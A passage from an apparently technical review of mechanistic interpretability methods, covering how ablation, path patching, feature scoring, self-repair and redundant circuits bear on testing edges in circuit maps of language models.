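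Ablating single features is a better test. The gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the regression in only 17–35%, which is worse than chance. The regression did so badly largely because it used only the last token of each prompt. It predicted no effect for features inactive there, and Guo and colleagues counted these predictions as wrong. Averaging over all tokens nearly eliminated this problem, but the regression's sign then disagreed with the gradient's about half the time in the Gemma models.

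The most informative experiment used each score to select up to ten features and removed them together on new prompts. The table gives the average size of the effect on the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
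| Regression slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 |

Selecting features by gradient gave more influential sets than selecting them by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. Like correlation, FDFI uses only recorded data, but it accounts for dependence among features when scoring them. It beat correlation in three of the four models, which suggests that accounting for dependence can help find influential features. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because FDFI used 7,063 prompts, while the correlations used at most 200 per task.

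FDFI could still rank features badly. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing FDFI's top feature raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Recovered features that never fire

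Researchers also judge SAEs by whether their features point in the right directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this criterion on a small artificial network whose true features are known. Bal counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction (an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90). Bal then checked whether that SAE feature became active when the true feature was present. If it never did, ablating it could not have any effect, and Bal called the match causally inert.

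The abstract wrongly states that up to 77% of recovered features were inert in a poorly trained SAE. The figure comes from a first run in which 17 of 22 best matches were inert, but most of those matches fell below the 0.90 threshold for recovery, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having met it. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter control of the computation, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. A trial on GPT-2 Small with a lower threshold of 0.5 recovered 7 of 83 concepts, one of which was inert.

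The inert matches in the corrected run occurred because the network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each pair. SAE activations can't go below zero, so that feature could be active for only one member of the pair, but ignoring the sign counted it as a match for both. Correlating activations would have revealed the error, because the SAE feature never fires for the other member and so wouldn't correlate with it.

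Ablation was also an incomplete test here. The SAE feature was already zero, so zeroing it changed nothing, and the direction appeared to have no influence on the missing member of the pair. But when Bal set the same feature to a negative value, the missing member appeared strongly in the network's output.

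## How far ablation can serve as the ground truth

The natural way to test an edge between two units is to change the first and see whether the second responds. A common cause can't create a false edge in this test. But the result still depends on the value the researcher sets the first unit to and on how the rest of the network responds, so two researchers can ablate the same unit and get opposite results that are both correct.

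### What takes the unit's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, review the usual replacements. Each answers a different question.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the unit contributes nothing? | The unit may never be near zero in normal use |
| The unit's average | What if the unit stops varying between inputs? | The average may be a value that never occurs |
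| Its value on a random input (resampled) | What if the unit responds to the wrong input? | The value may contradict the other units |
| Its value on a matched input | Does the detail that differs between the two inputs matter? | Someone has to construct the matched inputs |

Setting neurons to zero can give completely different results from replacing their activations with typical values. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that had large effects when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right option (its logit minus the other option's) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 reduced the preference by 24%. But giving the neurons their average values, or their values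 from other capital questions, changed almost nothing. These replacements barely alter the activations, since a typical one has a magnitude of 2.53 and differs from its neuron's average by only 0.12.

The model apparently relies on these neurons for any question of this kind, but nothing suggests that they carry information specific to Paris. Zero ablation would draw an edge from them to the answer, while mean ablation would leave it out. Mean or resampled ablation is the fairer comparison for checking a correlation map, because correlation measures only how units vary together and can't detect the influence of a unit that stays constant.

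Zero is also an arbitrary value for most units, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. SAE features are a partial exception, since they are zero on most tokens.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of what the unit conveyed about the input, and spoofing, which is the confusion that the replacement value causes, for instance by contradicting other units. To keep spoofing low, they replace the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to continue a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the best constant did only 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average value and 18% as much as a resampled value. Most of what the usual ablations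 measured was therefore spoofing. However, even the best constant can convey something that all prompts in a task share, so Yavuz's 12 neurons would probably look unimportant under this method.

### How large a change an ablation makes

None of the usual methods controls the size of the change, which is the objection of Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its counterpart, with average $m$, then replacing it with $v$ amounts to a dose of

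$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the distinction between the two statements, and −1 sets the neuron to its value on the counterpart statement. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Zeroing it on the true statement is a dose of −2, which pushes it past its value on the false one. Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was supposed to remove.

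An ablation always shows how the model behaves under that change, even if it creates a combination of activations that the data never contained. How well it shows what a unit does in normal use also depends on the dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later units varied nearly in proportion to the dose between −1 and 1, and levelled off below −1. An ablation that stays within the natural range is therefore a better guide to normal use.

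### Total and direct effects

Zeroing a unit and letting the rest of the network respond measures the unit's total effect. Suppose X drives Y with weight 1 and M with weight −0.8, and M drives Y with weight 1. If X is 1, then M is −0.8 and Y is 0.2. Zeroing X moves Y only from 0.2 to 0, because M goes to zero as well. Zeroing X while holding M at −0.8 moves Y from 0.2 to −0.8, and this change of 1 is X's direct effect.

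Path patching measures direct effects in the same way, by changing one route and holding the others fixed. Researchers run the model normally, record every activation and take a replacement value for the source unit, often from a second prompt. They then recompute the target's input with only the source's contribution replaced. Because the residual stream is a sum, this means subtracting one vector and adding another. The target's response gives the strength of the edge. In a final run, researchers can insert the target's new activation to see whether the edge affects the model's answer.

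Interventions on one unit at a time can't always replace this procedure. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives an example with two systems. In both, C switches on $A_1$, $A_2$ can be on only if $A_1$ is on, and the output needs both $A_2$ and C. In the first system, the output also needs $A_1$ directly. Forcing $A_1$ off switches off $A_2$ and the output in both systems. Forcing $A_2$ on also gives the same output in both, because the output needs C, and C switches on $A_1$. Only forcing $A_1$ off and $A_2$ on together reveals the direct edge from $A_1$ to the output.

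Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on the map. If the map left out M, the direct effect of X on Y would be 0.2.

### When either of two units is enough

Let $z = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs at 1. Zeroing either input alone leaves $z$ at 1 because the other is still 1, but zeroing both lowers $z$ to 0. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore find no edges, although both inputs influence $z$.

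If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always move together, the recordings look the same as in the earlier example, where $z$ copied $x_1$ and ignored $x_2$. In that example, ablation corrected the correlation map by removing a false edge. Here both edges in the correlation map are real, and ablating one unit at a time would wrongly remove them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the on/off version of this case. A common test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives. A circuit with only the first input passes this test, as does one with only the second or one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which input to include, because the two are interchangeable. If both inputs are off, turning on either one turns on the output, which shows that each has an edge to the output. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance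 which interventions will separate redundant paths.

### Self-repair in language models

Redundancy of this kind is common enough in language models to have a name, self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as the gap between what a head contributes directly to the right token's logit and what the model loses without that head. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3. (Xu read the small rise in Pythia's loss this way, though a shift shared by all logits explains most of it.)

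Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for what the ablation removed. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits, so removing a head that makes the stream larger scales up everything else.

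The best-studied case is the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where three heads copy the right name to the output. According to Gong and colleagues, ablating all three reduces the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant unit. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once with the three main heads already removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. A true backup head ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the normal model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did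 not expose the backups. The method needs only two runs per candidate, but it requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some units, like M in the earlier example, oppose a signal all the time, and that removing the signal merely removes the opposition. They dispute that later units switch on to compensate. *Copy Suppression* had already found something similar in 2023, attributing 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two heads that normally reduce the score of the name the model is about to predict. Of 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested in their four models, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by passing it on. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted their account.

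Rushing and Nanda had thought a single mechanism unlikely, and the newer evidence doesn't quite overturn that, because it comes mainly from one kind of question and three of the ten heads did not fit. Whether a unit constantly opposes a signal or is a dormant backup matters for a circuit map, because a constantly opposing unit has an edge in the normal model that path patching can find, while a dormant backup shows its influence only after something else has failed.

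Self-repair may also become less of a problem as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits to the right name in Pythia models of different sizes. They split the loss at the output, $H$, exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the contribution Gupta and colleagues removed, $R$ the weakening of opposing heads, $B$ the net response of all other components and $N$ the effect of normalisation. In the model with 410 million parameters, $R$, $B$ and $N$ added up to about 0.55, so the output ended slightly better than before the removal. In the model with 12 billion, they added up to only 0.12, and 0.38 of the loss remained. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family of models, but only on this task.

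Most of these measurements are of the model's final output. An edge test that records the target unit itself is not affected by repair that happens after that unit, but it can still miss an edge when another path compensates at the target, as in the maximum example. In the animal experiments the error went the other way, with temporary silencing doing more damage than a permanent lesion.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

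Redundancy also allows different circuits to pass the same tests. In a second study, Yavuz asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz then set 12 neurons to the values they have when the question is who the main character is. The models came to prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba) in 28 of 32 cases, but never did so when the neurons were chosen at random. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

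Such subsets don't have to duplicate each other. Suppose a group has 12 neurons, and ablating each one lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 2, ablating any three reverses it, and the group contains four separate sets of three. If the lead is 6, it takes seven, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and separate subsets worked in 13 of 15 cases with a small lead but only 4 of 13 with a large one, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the data.

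In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different circuits that do the same task. They trained a program to select edges in GPT-2 that could do the IOI task on their own, then trained it again with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of roughly 32,500, and both get every answer right. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

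Chen and colleagues conclude that several largely separate circuits coexist in the model and support the task in normal operation. But removing the first circuit from the full model reduces accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges are still in place. The second circuit therefore cannot take over from the first in the full model. The search also favoured circuits whose removal would ruin performance. Running one circuit alone means zeroing about 31,000 edges, and such a drastic change may be part of the reason different circuits can be found.

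Other papers suggest the same. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists 56 logical formulas for a simple on/off function and finds that four of them map validly onto one small network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a case in Llama 2 in which several circuits write the answer at the same time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible analysis choices and gets circuits that are not even functionally interchangeable.

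These findings undermine claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour, but they weaken claims about single edges much less. Even if many circuits can do the task, replacing one unit's activation with a given value on a given prompt either changes another unit or doesn't.

### The same feature in another autoencoder

A feature can also depend on the training run of the SAE that produced it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs from different random starting points in each of three settings and paired features across SAEs by the similarity of their directions. Li then ablated each feature and, separately, its partner. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change.

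In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random directions, so the matches are not accidental. But the directions had to be very similar for a pair to pass. In the worst setting, 208 of 512 fairly close matches failed. A stricter rule, based only on how closely the directions agree, mispredicted whether a pair would pass in at most 3.4% of cases. Combining several features to imitate the original rarely made up for a poor match.

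An edge between two features can carry over to new SAEs only if both features do. If 41% of features carry over, independently at each end, at most about 17% of edges could survive a change of SAEs at both layers. An edge that disappears this way may still have described a real influence between two directions, but it is less useful as a fact about the model. Language models may give different figures, and maps of plain neurons avoid the problem.

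### The cost of testing every edge

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. With 16,384 features in each, there are $25 \times 16{,}384^2$, or about 6.7 billion, pairs of features in adjacent layers. A single run with one feature ablated shows the response of every later feature, so $26 \times 16{,}384 = 425{,}984$ runs would cover all the pairs on one prompt. Far fewer runs are needed in practice, because zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing.

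Ablation runs measure total effects. For adjacent layers, the map has no features between source and target, so the total effect is also the direct effect. For more distant pairs of neurons or transcoder features, a second run per source can isolate the direct effect by holding the outputs of all later components at their recorded values and measuring the input each one receives.

Testing for redundancy takes more runs than ablating features one at a time, because features that duplicate each other have to be ablated together. Ablating every pair would take about 91 billion runs per prompt. Correlations could help choose which pairs to try, since features that duplicate each other should often be active together, though a backup that stays inactive until the other feature is ablated might not be.

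### Models with known circuits

Researchers can also check a map against a network whose circuit they already know. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the program determines the circuit. InterpBench uses small transformers trained to follow a prescribed circuit, which makes their weights more like an ordinary model's. Weight-sparse transformers have no prescribed circuit, but training forces most of their weights to zero, which leaves far fewer paths to check.

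Yin and colleagues tested their regression on small transformers with built-in circuits. A more demanding test would give these models inputs whose properties tend to occur together, as topics and words do in ordinary text. It would then count the false edges that plain correlation, partial correlation and regression each produce. A method can score well on uncorrelated inputs without having to account for a common cause.

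Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks like Tracr assume a single correct mechanism. This criticism is fair for scoring whole circuits but weaker for scoring individual edges, because if a compiled model has no path between two units, an edge between them is false whichever circuit is taken as correct. The greater worry is that compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that scores well on them may not work as well on trained models.

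### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should match each causal claim to the kind of evidence behind it. They distinguish three levels, and evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. For example, observations can show that activity in some layer predicts whether a model refuses harmful requests. Interventions can show that changing this activity changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is that the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different.

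Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. This was a pilot study, and the figure depends on reading words such as "encodes" as causal claims.

Correlations, partial correlations and Ising couplings are all observational by this standard, however many variables they control for. An ablation supports the claim that one unit influences another on the tested prompts, with the chosen replacement activation. It does not show that the first unit is necessary in general or that no other unit could have the same effect.

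Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without further supervision, partly because someone has to specify what stays fixed. That seems too strict for claims about individual units. An artificial network usually computes the same activations each time it reads a prompt, so rerunning it with one activation changed shows what would have happened in that particular case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a more useful distinction. The effect of a fully specified intervention has a single correct value, but the paper argues that a large effect does not show that the mechanism resides in the component, since another path may be able to produce the same behaviour.
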